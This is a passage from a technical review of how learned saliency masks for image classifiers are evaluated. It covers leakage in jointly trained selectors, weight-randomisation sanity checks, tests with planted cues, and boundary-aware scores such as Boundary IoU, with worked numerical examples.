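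Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 inputs, few enough that they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of inputs. EVAL-X gave AUROC scores at most 0.027 lower than the separate models did, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It ranked the four methods in the same order as the separate models on two of the three datasets and swapped the bottom two on the third. Nobody could repeat this check on photographs, which have too many subsets of pixels to train a model for each.

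On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected parts gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking shows that REAL-X keeps parts doctors find useful, but it can't show that a model relies on them, since a heart outlined by hand would also have ranked well.

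### Frozen classifiers and retrained ones

The one-pixel code only works if the predictor can learn it. Stalder and colleagues freeze the classifiers they explain, so VGG-16 can't learn that a lone pixel in some position means "cat". Their mask network can still exploit anything VGG-16 already responds to, such as a cat's silhouette or a faint adversarial pattern. It can also recognise the cat independently of VGG-16 and outline it, much as the selector recognises the 7.

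Jethani and colleagues describe a related problem with features that only determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for troponin can determine whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative. In their artificial data, one input determines which of two formulas produces the label. REAL-X always selected this input, but the jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, because the predictor can already infer the formula from which other inputs were selected.

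A frozen classifier can't learn to read the selection in this way, but a fixed filler can cause a similar omission. For example, a classifier might use the sky to tell day from night, then use headlights at night and body colour by day. A black filler makes any sky it replaces look like night. The mask for a night picture could therefore leave out the sky without changing the score, even though the classifier uses it.

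Encoding also becomes possible again when a test retrains the classifier. In one such test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers hide the marked pixels in every picture and train a new classifier on the results, so that the edited pictures are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the mask is good, the new classifier should have low accuracy, because the evidence is gone.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain how the shape of the hidden region can spoil this test. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct mask hides the object, but the new classifier can still answer correctly from the position of the hole, so the test gives the mask a poor score.

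They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a classifier on the binary masks without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full pictures. Their masks came from gradient methods, which mark scattered pixels. Masks in the shape of whole objects could reveal at least as much about the class. A mask can do this without being faulty, since a correct mask for a whole cat will be shaped like a cat. But the accuracy of a retrained classifier therefore can't be credited to the visible pixels.

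Rong and colleagues fill in the removed pixels so that the removed region is hard to detect. They estimate each pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. They then compared two versions of the test, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. The rankings of eight saliency methods under the two versions had a correlation of −0.01 with a constant filler and 0.61 with the new one.

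The new filler also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping the retraining cut the time for one saliency method from over an hour to 33 seconds. However, Rong and colleagues hid pixels at random when they tested how well a network could spot the filled ones. Filling a large connected hole would leave a smooth patch, which is probably much easier to spot.

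Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, kept joint training but changed the filler. They replace each hidden value with a random draw from the values that input takes across the dataset, so the predictor can't recognise a hidden input by a fixed value such as zero. On artificial data like that of Jethani and colleagues, their method identified the deciding input in 100% of cases in its median run, compared with about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. REAL-X also reached 100%, but took 76 seconds, compared with five for the new method.

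Most of these experiments used tabular data rather than images. Ellinson and colleagues rule out leakage in theory only for binary masks and for replacement values that fit the visible ones. Sampling each pixel of a photograph separately would produce speckle, which a jointly trained predictor could learn to recognise.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

With a frozen classifier, the main concern is whether the mask network would have drawn the same masks regardless of what the classifier had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the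 others. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the classifier has learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The masks from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change even when every layer was random. Two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the values were scrambled. Those methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture's structure remains in the mask.

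They also ran an edge detector on three photographs. It marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a classifier nor training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Some of the edges fell on parts of the image that seemed relevant to the class. A map can therefore look convincing because it follows an object's outline, even if it contains no information about the classifier.

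This test needs a change before it can work on a mask network. Scrambling the classifier after training would leave every mask the same, so one has to train the mask network again:

1. Train two mask networks on the real classifier from different random starts, and measure how much their masks overlap on unseen pictures.
2. Randomise the classifier's weights and train a third mask network with the same pictures, labels and penalties.
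3. Measure how much the third network's masks overlap with those of the other two.

If the overlap in step 3 is about as high as in step 1, the masks come from the pictures and labels. A much lower overlap is only limited evidence that the masks depend on what the classifier has learned. A random classifier gives the mask network almost no guidance, so the masks would probably shrink to shapeless blobs. The same mask network might still outline whole objects for every trained classifier, whatever regions it relies on.

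A harder version of this check could use another test from Adebayo and colleagues. They shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a classifier still responds strongly to its training pictures, but the labels have nothing to do with the objects. If a mask network trained on this classifier and the shuffled labels drew neat object outlines, that would be a warning sign, but not proof, because a classifier can memorise a picture by its main object.

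Stalder and colleagues cite the randomisation results as a reason to distrust gradient methods, but they do not report testing their own masks this way. Each extra mask network would have taken them up to two days to train on COCO-2014.

Weight randomisation is still used in recent work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer called HiT, finds little similarity between the maps before and after, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which could also be true of maps that highlight the wrong regions.

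### Swapping classifiers

Comparing two trained classifiers avoids the problem of the empty signal. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate mask network for each of three ImageNet classifiers. The masks' localisation error was 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. AlexNet's masks were slightly larger and stronger, which Dabkowski and Gal attribute to a weaker classifier needing more evidence. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar.

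The difference for AlexNet suggests that the classifier has some influence on the mask. The other two classifiers may have similar masks because they use the same regions, since both are accurate and learned from the same pictures. But all three mask networks also contain the same frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and only the layers after it learn from the classifier being explained. This shared part could also produce similar masks for different classifiers.

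Dabkowski and Gal also trained a mask network from random weights on CIFAR-10 and obtained clear masks. They conclude that the method doesn't need a pre-trained part, which might add its own biases. Training from random weights removes one possible source of object knowledge, but the training labels remain another.

Trędowicz and colleagues found very little overlap between the masks for two classifiers of different design, but they optimised each mask separately, with no shared network. Swapping masks between classifiers could show which explanation fits Dabkowski and Gal's masks. Each classifier would be tested with its own masks and with the other's, at equal mask area. If each keeps its score better with its own masks, those masks contain something specific to it. If both do equally well with either set, the masks may be generic or the classifiers may use the same evidence. Stalder and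 colleagues could have made this comparison, since they had mask networks for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

### Cues and grids with a known answer

Swapping classifiers is inconclusive when nobody knows which regions they use. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a classifier that relies on evidence in a known location. For example, they could stamp a small yellow square at a random place on every cat picture in the training set and on no other pictures. Many classifiers would learn the square because it is easier to detect than a cat.

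Before looking at any masks, the experimenters would have to confirm that the classifier relies on the square rather than the cat. A dog picture with the square should get a high score for "cat", and a cat picture without it should get a low one. If the classifier uses both the square and the cat, the correct mask is no longer known. Once the classifier passes this check, the most informative test picture is the dog with the square. A cat mask that depends on the classifier should cover the square, while a mask network that only detects cats should return an almost empty mask.

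Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, describe a thought experiment with a similar structure. Every picture in a dataset shows the same image twice, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right, and they are equally accurate. The correct masks for the two classifiers have no pixels in common, even though the classifiers agree on every picture.

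Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) turned this idea into a practical test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, using image grids in which some cells cannot affect the output. For example, a grid of four pictures might have cats in the top left and bottom right, with the classifier connected so that only the top-left cell can change the score for "cat". A mask that depends on the classifier should have nearly all its area in that cell. A mask that outlines every cat would have about half its area there, and a uniform mask would have a quarter.

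The mask network would have to train on such grids; otherwise, a poor result might only mean that the grids were unfamiliar. Convolutional networks tend to treat the same content alike wherever it appears, so the mask network may also have difficulty marking one cat while leaving an identical one unmarked. This would still be a limitation, since the mask would misrepresent which regions the classifier relies on. But a good result wouldn't show where the mask should lie within the connected cell, and it would hold only for the classifier built for the test.

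### Training against one classifier or many

In their own experiments, Żołna and colleagues didn't try to explain a particular classifier. They wanted masks that mark every part of a picture that any classifier could use. They achieve this by training the classifier and the mask network in turns:

1. The classifier trains on the original pictures and on pictures with the marked region hidden, so it learns to use whatever evidence the mask has missed.
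2. The current version of the classifier joins a pool of earlier versions.
3. The mask network trains against one classifier from the pool, which is the newest version half the time.

Training the mask network against a pool of classifiers instead of a single fixed one reduced its localisation error on ImageNet from 53.5% to 36.1%. Phang and colleagues also found that a classifier pool improved localisation for soft masks, though by less.

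Better localisation doesn't make these masks better explanations of any one classifier. If one classifier in the pool uses a dog's head, another its legs and a third its fur, the mask has to cover the whole dog. A box around this mask fits the labelled box well, but the mask includes parts that each classifier ignores. In the example with two copies, the mask would cover both, and half of it would be wrong for either classifier. The masks are also broad because Żołna and colleagues set the area penalty so that they cover about half the picture on average.

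The baseline's high error doesn't mean that it describes its fixed classifier accurately, either. Żołna and colleagues say its masks contained adversarial patterns. They used no total variation penalty, while Dabkowski and Gal used one and reached an error of 36.7% with a fixed ResNet-50, although they drew their boxes differently. Much of the gap in Żołna and colleagues' experiment may therefore arise because their fixed-classifier training was vulnerable to such patterns.

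### True labels or the classifier's predictions

The labels used in training can also weaken the mask's dependence on the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal found that when they trained the mask network only with true labels, it masked the dominant object regardless of the label requested. They therefore requested a false label 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which doesn't depend on the classifier. This trains the network to return an empty mask for a false label, even if the classifier gives that label a high score.

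Stalder and colleagues also trained with true labels rather than the classifier's predictions, and gave two reasons. Using predictions is more complicated because it requires a cut-off above which a class counts as present. Training with true labels also produces masks for objects that the classifier misses. Stalder and colleagues add that predictions might suit a classifier that often reports absent classes on its training pictures, which theirs did not.

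Producing masks for objects the classifier missed helps find those objects, but it is a questionable way to explain the classifier. If the classifier gives "chair" a low score, the mask network still learns to select a region that makes the classifier output "chair". It may find one, as Gupta and colleagues did when they made a convincing mask for "frog" on a picture of a bird.

The classifier's mistakes are therefore the most informative cases for telling an explanation from an object detector.

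| Object in the picture | Classifier reports it | Mask that follows the classifier | Mask that follows the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Marks a region | Marks a region |
| Yes | No | Nearly empty | Marks a region |
| No | Yes | Marks a region | Nearly empty |
| No | No | Nearly empty | Nearly empty |

Stalder and colleagues' supplement contains some evidence from the third row. In one picture without a bottle, the mask network marks a sizeable region for "bottle", and VGG-16 gives that class a probability of over 60%. They report two similar cases, one with ResNet-50. Since a mask that followed the true labels would tend to be empty in these cases, the examples suggest that the masks follow the classifier's errors.

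Another possible explanation is that both networks learned to mistake some vases for bottles because they were trained on the same pictures. Training a mask network on a classifier that doesn't make this mistake could help test this. If the new mask network still marked the vase as a bottle, the error would probably come from the pictures.

The evidence is also very limited. The supplement shows eight random pictures for each classifier, with the five classes that have the largest average mask values. Stalder and colleagues write that these averages usually correlate with the classifier's scores, but give no correlation coefficient. They suggest that when the two disagree, the mask network may have learned to detect the objects better than the classifier. If so, those masks belong in the second row of the table and don't explain what the classifier did.

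A larger test would need no new training. On the VOC-2007 test set, VGG-16 finds only 63.9% of the correct labels, and 11.6% of the labels it predicts are wrong. On COCO-2014, both classifiers miss more than half of the correct labels. One could measure the mask area for every missed object and every wrongly predicted label, and compare it with the area for the same classes when the classifier is right. Large masks for missed objects would mean that the masks depend on the objects in the image rather than on the classifier's output, even if they score well on images the classifier gets right.

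## Why common scores miss whether a mask follows object boundaries

A mask can depend on the classifier and still have its edge in the wrong place. Stalder and colleagues warn that common metrics may not convey how tightly their masks follow object boundaries. They still report several of these metrics, which compare each mask with outlines that people drew around the objects, and their results support the warning for the metrics they chose. But segmentation researchers, who train programs to outline objects, have other scores that measure how closely a mask's edge matches the object's.

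### Scores that count pixels

Stalder and colleagues used the 210 VOC-2007 test pictures that come with object outlines and 1,000 randomly chosen COCO-2014 pictures, and made masks for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each picture, they merged the masks for the labelled classes into one mask m. The reference g is 1 inside the outlines of those classes and 0 elsewhere. Besides the saliency metric, they computed three scores on the soft masks, without thresholding, and averaged each over the pictures:

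accuracy = mean of 1 − |m − g|

mean absolute error = mean of |m − g|

soft IoU = (sum of min(m, g)) / (sum of max(m, g))

For example, if an object covers the first two pixels in a row of four, g is 1, 1, 0, 0. Suppose the mask fades across the edge with the values 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0. The absolute errors are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 0.2 and the accuracy is 0.8. The soft IoU is (1 + 0.6)/(1 + 1 + 0.4), or about 0.67.

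Accuracy and absolute error measure the same thing, so a mask that does well on both has passed only one test. For Stalder and colleagues' own masks on VOC-2007 with VGG-16, the two scores are 74.60% and 25.40%, which add up to 100%. The other VOC-2007 pairs also add up to 100%, and the COCO-2014 pairs fall short of it by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Soft IoU adds information, but it mixes the mask's shape with its grey level. A mask that follows the object's outline perfectly and has a value of 0.6 everywhere inside gets a soft IoU of 0.6. *Attention IoU* (2025) proposes a version that first divides each map by its total, so this mask would score 1. This version doesn't penalize a uniform grey, but it still adds up overlap across the whole picture.

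### Masks without an edge that score well

The constant masks from the saliency comparison serve as baselines here too. An all-zero mask matches every background pixel, so its accuracy equals the background's share of the image. An all-one mask has a soft IoU equal to the objects' share. The table gives accuracy, then soft IoU, both in per cent.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
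|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 66.29 / 0 | 66.29 / 0 | 70.39 / 0 | 70.39 / 0 |
| All one | 33.71 / 33.71 | 33.71 / 33.71 | 29.61 / 29.61 | 29.61 / 29.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.53 / 28.78 | 68.54 / 30.75 | 66.31 / 25.63 | 67.25 / 24.84 |
| RISE | 56.98 / 28.62 | 57.37 / 28.42 | 52.35 / 25.50 | 55.05 / 25.98 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 63.91 / 34.95 | 61.43 / 34.88 | 57.01 / 29.23 | 56.92 / 29.75 |
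| iGOS++ | 70.17 / 24.05 | 69.23 / 24.25 | 68.70 / 20.35 | 69.57 / 21.63 |
| Adapted Dabkowski–Gal | 59.63 / 39.94 | 50.77 / 36.46 | 39.18 / 31.16 | 41.40 / 30.76 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 74.60 / 38.04 | 73.56 / 34.23 | 69.90 / 31.59 | 65.30 / 27.42 |

On COCO-2014, no method scores higher on accuracy than the all-zero mask, which shows nothing, with either classifier. With ResNet-50, Stalder and colleagues' masks reach 65.30%, compared with 70.39% for the all-zero mask. They also score lower than the all-one mask on soft IoU, at 27.42% compared with 29.61%. A constant mask has no edges, so neither score can be measuring how well a mask's edges fit the object.

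Stalder and colleagues describe the adapted Dabkowski–Gal masks as leaking over object borders, yet on VOC-2007 with VGG-16 these masks have the higher soft IoU, 39.94% against 38.04%. Their accuracy is 15 points lower.

IoU and accuracy disagree because they penalize oversized masks differently. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels. A binary mask that covers only half of it has an IoU of 50/100, or 0.50. A mask that covers the whole object and 50 background pixels has an IoU of 100/150, or 0.67. Both masks get 50 pixels wrong, so their accuracy is the same. Stalder and colleagues themselves note that IoU may favour very large masks.

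IoU with the whole object can underrate a mask when the classifier uses only part of that object. If a dog's head makes up a fifth of the dog's area in a picture, a mask that fits the head perfectly has an IoU of 0.20. If the dog covers a third of the picture, a mask that selects the entire picture scores higher, at 0.33.

Constant masks reveal similar weaknesses in other kinds of score. Average Drop, a widely used score, measures how much confidence the classifier loses when it receives only the highlighted region. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an all-one map can get the best possible result on this score.

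The accuracy and IoU results still have some value because the two scores are biased in different directions. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, Stalder and colleagues' masks have the highest accuracy and the second-highest soft IoU of the six methods. Masks that were far too small or far too large would be unlikely to do this well on both scores, so the result is fair evidence that these masks cover roughly the right part of the picture. The same scores on COCO-2014 with ResNet-50 don't support that conclusion.

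### What an error at the edge costs

The edge contributes little to common scores. The table compares three faulty masks for a disc-shaped object with a radius of 60 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The first mask is binary but extends 3 pixels beyond the object on all sides. The second has an exact outer edge but a hole with a radius of 18 pixels in the middle. The third is in the right place, but its edge fades from 1 to 0 over 10 pixels.

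| Mask | Mean absolute error | Soft IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, 3 pixels too wide | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| Exact edge, hole in the middle | 2.0% | 0.91 |
| Edge blurred over 10 pixels | 1.9% | 0.92 |

The IoU is 60²/63² for the first mask and (60² − 18²)/60² for the second. Both round to 0.91, even though the first mask has no correct edge anywhere and the second has a perfect outer edge. The blurred mask scores slightly higher than both. A reader given only these scores could not tell which mask had which fault.

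The scores in the larger table are also much too low for small edge errors to explain them. A mask that erred only by extending too far would need its edge 37 pixels outside this disc to bring the IoU down to 0.38. Most of the shortfall must come from larger errors, such as missing parts of objects, extra background or grey values, so a method could improve its edges by a few pixels and hardly change its average score.

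Averaging IoU over thresholds doesn't help much. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) computes each map's IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, so that nobody has to pick one. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the blurred disc still has an average IoU of 0.92.

The same thing happens with real maps. *ShapBPT* (2026) describes a method for building maps from regions that follow the picture's edges. Its evaluation used 574 ImageNet pictures with exact object outlines, and scored each map by its best IoU over all thresholds and by the area under the IoU curve. Grad-CAM's IoU scores were similar to the new method's, although its maps were visibly more blurred. *ShapBPT* remarks that the two scores apparently don't capture this difference well.

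### Boxes and points

Bounding-box scores don't reflect a mask's outline because they are computed only from the rectangle around it. After thresholding a mask, Phang and colleagues keep its largest connected piece and draw the tightest rectangle around it. A disc, a diamond and a solid square of the same width and height produce the same box. In their tests, a mask of the whole picture reached an F1 of 59.8, better than three of the four models in the comparison of soft and discrete masks with inpainting.

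The pointing game uses even less of the mask. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) describes it as checking whether the most salient pixel lies inside the object's box. A binary mask has no single most salient pixel. Byra and Skibbe rejected the pointing game for this kind of reason and instead measured precision, the share of the mask that lies inside the object's outline.

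*Extremal Contours* (2025) explains a classifier's decision with a closed contour, so the position of the edge is especially important. But it compares its explanations with the object using two similar measures: the share of the map's total value that falls inside the annotation, and the share of the map's top-ranked pixels that do. A small square in the middle of a dog gets a perfect score on precision and on the first of these measures, although no part of the square's edge touches the dog's outline.

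### Scoring only the pixels near the edge

Segmentation researchers have faced the same problem. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) shows a predicted mask of a horse that scores an ordinary IoU of 89% despite its blobby edges. An object's area grows with the square of its width, while the length of its outline grows only in proportion to the width. In a large object, interior pixels therefore far outnumber those near the edge, and errors at the edge barely lower the score.

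Their alternative works as follows:

1. Choose a distance d in pixels.
2. Keep only the pixels of the true object that lie within d of its outline.
3. Keep only the pixels of the mask that lie within d of the mask's own edge.
4. Divide the overlap of these two bands by the total area they cover.

With d = 3, the true disc's band runs from a radius of 57 to 60. The band of the mask that is 3 pixels too wide runs from 60 to 63, so the two don't overlap and Boundary IoU is 0. The mask with a hole matches the true band exactly. However, the hole has an edge too, which adds a second band from 18 to 21. The score is

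(60² − 57²) / [(60² − 57²) + (21² − 18²)] = 351/468 = 0.75

The table adds a wider band and some more masks. The ring is a 3-pixel-wide outline of the disc, with nothing inside.

| Mask | Boundary IoU, d = 3 | Boundary IoU, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, 3 pixels too wide | 0 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge, hole in the middle | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Blurred edge, thresholded at 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred edge, thresholded at 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
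| Ring | 1 | 0.51 |

Boundary IoU depends heavily on d, the width of the band. Cheng and colleagues cite an older study in which two people's outlines of the same object seldom differed by more than 1% of the picture's diagonal, or about 3 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A 3-pixel band can therefore give a score of 0 for an error no larger than the disagreement between two careful people. Cheng and colleagues suggest 2% of the diagonal, about 6 pixels at this size, because two experts' outlines then had a median Boundary IoU above 0.9. Even with this wider band, the mask that is too wide scores far below the one with a hole.

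A fixed band also makes scores easier to compare across objects of different sizes. If the disc had a radius of 15 pixels instead of 60, a mask that was 3 pixels too wide would have an ordinary IoU of 0.69 instead of 0.91. With d = 6, its Boundary IoU would be 0.33 in both cases. In a real example, Cheng and colleagues compared two people's outlines of a fridge and of a wing less than a hundredth of its size. The ordinary IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, while the Boundary IoU was 0.87 and 0.81.

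One of their experiments is directly relevant to saliency methods that learn a coarse mask and enlarge it. They cropped the true outlines, reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged them again and thresholded the result. They scored these masks with average precision, which depends on how many objects have a mask with enough overlap. For large objects, the score was 95.0 out of 100 with ordinary IoU, but 73.0 with the version that includes Boundary IoU. For small objects, both versions gave 98.9. Fong and Vedaldi's grid is also 28 by 28, but it covers the whole picture instead of one object, so the edges of their masks are even coarser.

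Boundary IoU can also miss large errors. With d = 3, the ring in the table gets a perfect score although it leaves out nearly the whole disc. Saliency maps could easily score too well this way, since some gradient methods produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the lower of ordinary IoU and Boundary IoU, which for the ring is the ordinary IoU, about 0.10.

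Boundary IoU also requires a binary mask, and thresholding can hide a soft edge. Thresholding the blurred disc at 0.5 turns it into the exact disc, which gets a perfect score. At 0.1, the edge moves 4 pixels outwards and the score drops sharply. A soft mask should therefore have a high Boundary IoU at several thresholds for its edge to count as both sharp and well placed.

### Matching one edge to another

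Another group of scores compares the edges as lines. Researchers developed many of them for superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels that some programs use in place of single pixels. Such patches are useful only if they don't straddle the border between two objects. According to the benchmark *Superpixels* (2016), the most common measure of boundary adherence is boundary recall:

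boundary recall = (true boundary pixels with a predicted boundary pixel nearby) / (all true boundary pixels)

"Nearby" usually means within 2 pixels, as in *Uniform Information Segmentation* (2016) and *Fuzzy SLIC* (2018). The mask that is 3 pixels too wide has a boundary recall of 0 at this tolerance and 1 at a tolerance of 3 pixels. Cheng and colleagues criticise scores of this type for such jumps, and because a tolerance that is reasonable for a large object can count serious errors on a small one as correct.

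A mask can get high boundary recall just by having many edges. A mask of stripes 4 pixels wide has an edge within 2 pixels of every point in the picture, so it matches every object boundary. *Power-SLIC* (2020) describes a case in which boundary recall is high by definition while the segmentation gets worse. Measuring boundary precision as well, the share of the mask's edge that lies near a true boundary, corrects for this. For the disc with a hole, recall is 1, but precision is 60/(60 + 18), or 0.77, because the edge of the hole matches no true boundary. The boundary F-measure combines precision and recall.

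These scores also need a binary mask, but a measure from robot mapping does not. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) compares maps that give each cell of a floor plan a probability of containing an obstacle. Its boundary sharpness score is the map's average steepness at the true boundaries between free space and obstacles. On the blurred disc, the steepness at the true outline is 0.1 per pixel. If the blur were 4 pixels wide, it would be 0.25. The sharp mask that is 3 pixels too wide would score 0 because it is flat at the true outline. An edge scores well only if it is both steep and in the right place, as Stalder and colleagues claim their masks' edges are.

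Boundary IoU, boundary recall and the sharpness score all need a reliable outline, and the first two also need a threshold and a distance in pixels. Stalder and colleagues had outlines for all the pictures in their comparison, so they could have reported boundary scores. Cheng and colleagues note that the LVIS dataset has higher-quality outlines for the same pictures as COCO, so a better reference exists for COCO-2014. The quality of the reference matters more for boundary scores than for ordinary IoU, because an accurate mask edge scores poorly against an inaccurate outline.

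These measures are now routine in segmentation. *BoundMatch* (2025) reports Boundary IoU with a 5-pixel band and a boundary F-measure. *MIMONet* (2026), which covers salient object detection (outlining whatever stands out to people), cites earlier work that uses the IoU of boundaries as a training objective.

Evaluations of saliency maps have been slower to adopt scores that compare a mask's boundary with the object's. The closest recent example is the boundary mass ratio in *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), the share of a map's total value that lies along the map's own edge. It helps distinguish maps that highlight outlines from maps that highlight whole regions. But it doesn't use the object's outline, so moving a mask 50 pixels to the side wouldn't change the score as long as the mask stayed inside the picture.

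Stalder and colleagues are therefore right that common metrics may not show how tightly a mask follows object boundaries, but that doesn't mean only a visual comparison can.

### Wide masks on thin cracks

Where a mask's edge falls matters when someone uses the mask to measure an object. In *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*, Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure cracks in stone walls without outlining thousands of them by hand. They trained a classifier to tell cracked patches of wall from undamaged ones, then used explanations of its decisions as outlines of the cracks. They tested eight explanation methods, including the mask network of Stalder and colleagues.

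Forest and colleagues had to adapt the original method to their task. An image with its crack hidden should be classified as "undamaged", so they trained for that answer instead of for maximum uncertainty. They also lowered the limits on the mask's area to 0.1% and 15% of the image, from the 5% and 30% that they attribute to the original method.

The masks were still too wide. After thresholding, they covered 73.78% of the crack pixels, but only 18.18% of the pixels they marked belonged to a crack. They therefore marked about four times as many pixels as the cracks contained.

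The table compares final masks, after steps that close gaps and remove specks. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a reference picture changes gradually into the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's score back through its layers to the pixels. Forest and colleagues trained the U-Net, a segmentation network, on outlines drawn by people. The mask network's figures use a different automatic threshold from the figures for the other two explanation methods.

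| Method | IoU | Average error in maximum crack width |
|---|---|---|
| Mask network | 16.91% | 412% (29 pixels) |
| Integrated gradients | 16.10% | 269% (19 pixels) |
| LRP | 23.03% | 163% (12 pixels) |
| U-Net | 71.93% | 21% (2 pixels) |

The mask network has a slightly higher IoU than integrated gradients, but its error in crack width is about 10 pixels larger. Someone who chose between the two by IoU would pick the method that measures crack width less accurately.

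In another experiment, Forest and colleagues drew artificial cracks on undamaged patches and widened them in five steps. The area measured from a good mask should grow steadily. The average correlation between measured area and time step was −0.81 for the mask network, whose masks tended to shrink as the cracks widened, and 0.84 for LRP. The artificial cracks looked unlike real ones and made all the explanations worse, so this result is weaker evidence than the width errors.

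Forest and colleagues suggest two causes. A penalty on average area does too little to tighten a mask around something as thin as a crack, which typically covers about 1% of the picture, and black is a poor filler when the object itself is dark. Black filler could even reward a loose mask. If the mask matches the crack exactly, filling that area leaves a thin black line that the classifier probably still labels a crack. A wider mask leaves a broad black patch that looks less like one.

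Cracks are an extreme case, so these results don't show that the masks for cats and trains are equally loose. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which explains segmentation models instead of classifiers, reports that its maps can also miss fine boundary detail on thin structures.

The area limits could still affect ordinary photographs. If Stalder and colleagues used a minimum of 5%, as Forest and colleagues report, their objective penalises a correct mask for any smaller object. A ball with a radius of 15 pixels covers 1.4% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A circular mask covering 5% would have a radius of 28 pixels, so its edge would lie 13 pixels outside the ball. Other terms in the objective counteract this, but for small objects at least one term favours a mask larger than the object. Boundary scores grouped by object size would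 show how often this happens.

### When the object's outline is the wrong reference

A crack's outline is a reasonable guide to what the classifier should use, because the crack distinguishes a damaged patch from an undamaged one. In most photographs, the regions a classifier uses can differ from the object's outline. For example, it may use the tracks to recognize a train. A mask with better scores can therefore be a less accurate explanation.

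Stalder and colleagues assume in their comparison that an ideal mask covers the whole object. They acknowledge that a mask should sometimes cover only the relevant part, such as a face instead of a whole body, but say that the metrics, taken together, still allow a standardised assessment.

The reply is only partly convincing. A shared reference makes it possible to rank methods by how closely their masks resemble object outlines, which is useful to anyone who wants segmentations with little effort, as Forest and colleagues did. But standardising the comparison doesn't make it a test of explanations, because a method that correctly marks the face scores lower than one that fills in the body. Combining the metrics can't correct this, since they all use the same reference.

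Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, provide direct evidence that overlap with the object says little about what a classifier uses. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. Then they added random noise either to the object or to the background and recorded each classifier's accuracy. From the two accuracies they computed relative foreground sensitivity:

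sensitivity = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (largest gap possible at the same average accuracy)

For example, suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy, a gap of 20 points. Since the average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, from 100% to 40%, so the sensitivity is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

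All the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on clean pictures, but they differed widely in how much they relied on the object. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks relied on it much less than ordinary ResNets did. Moayeri and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps, thresholded them at 0.5 and measured their IoU with the object outlines. The average IoU was similar across the classifiers despite the large differences in reliance on the object.

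Grad-CAM may be too coarse to pick up the differences, and a better saliency method might have detected them. But a good explanation of a classifier that uses the background would then have had a lower IoU than a good explanation of one that uses the object. The IoU would have reflected which regions the classifiers used, not the quality of the explanations. Maps with especially poor alignment were some of the most useful in the study, because they helped Moayeri and colleagues find cases in which classifiers relied on water to recognise ships and on branches to recognise birds.

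Some researchers use separate terms for whether a mask matches a human outline and whether it shows what the classifier relies on. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, measures plausibility by overlap with an expert's outline. It separately removes pixels to test whether the classifier needs them.

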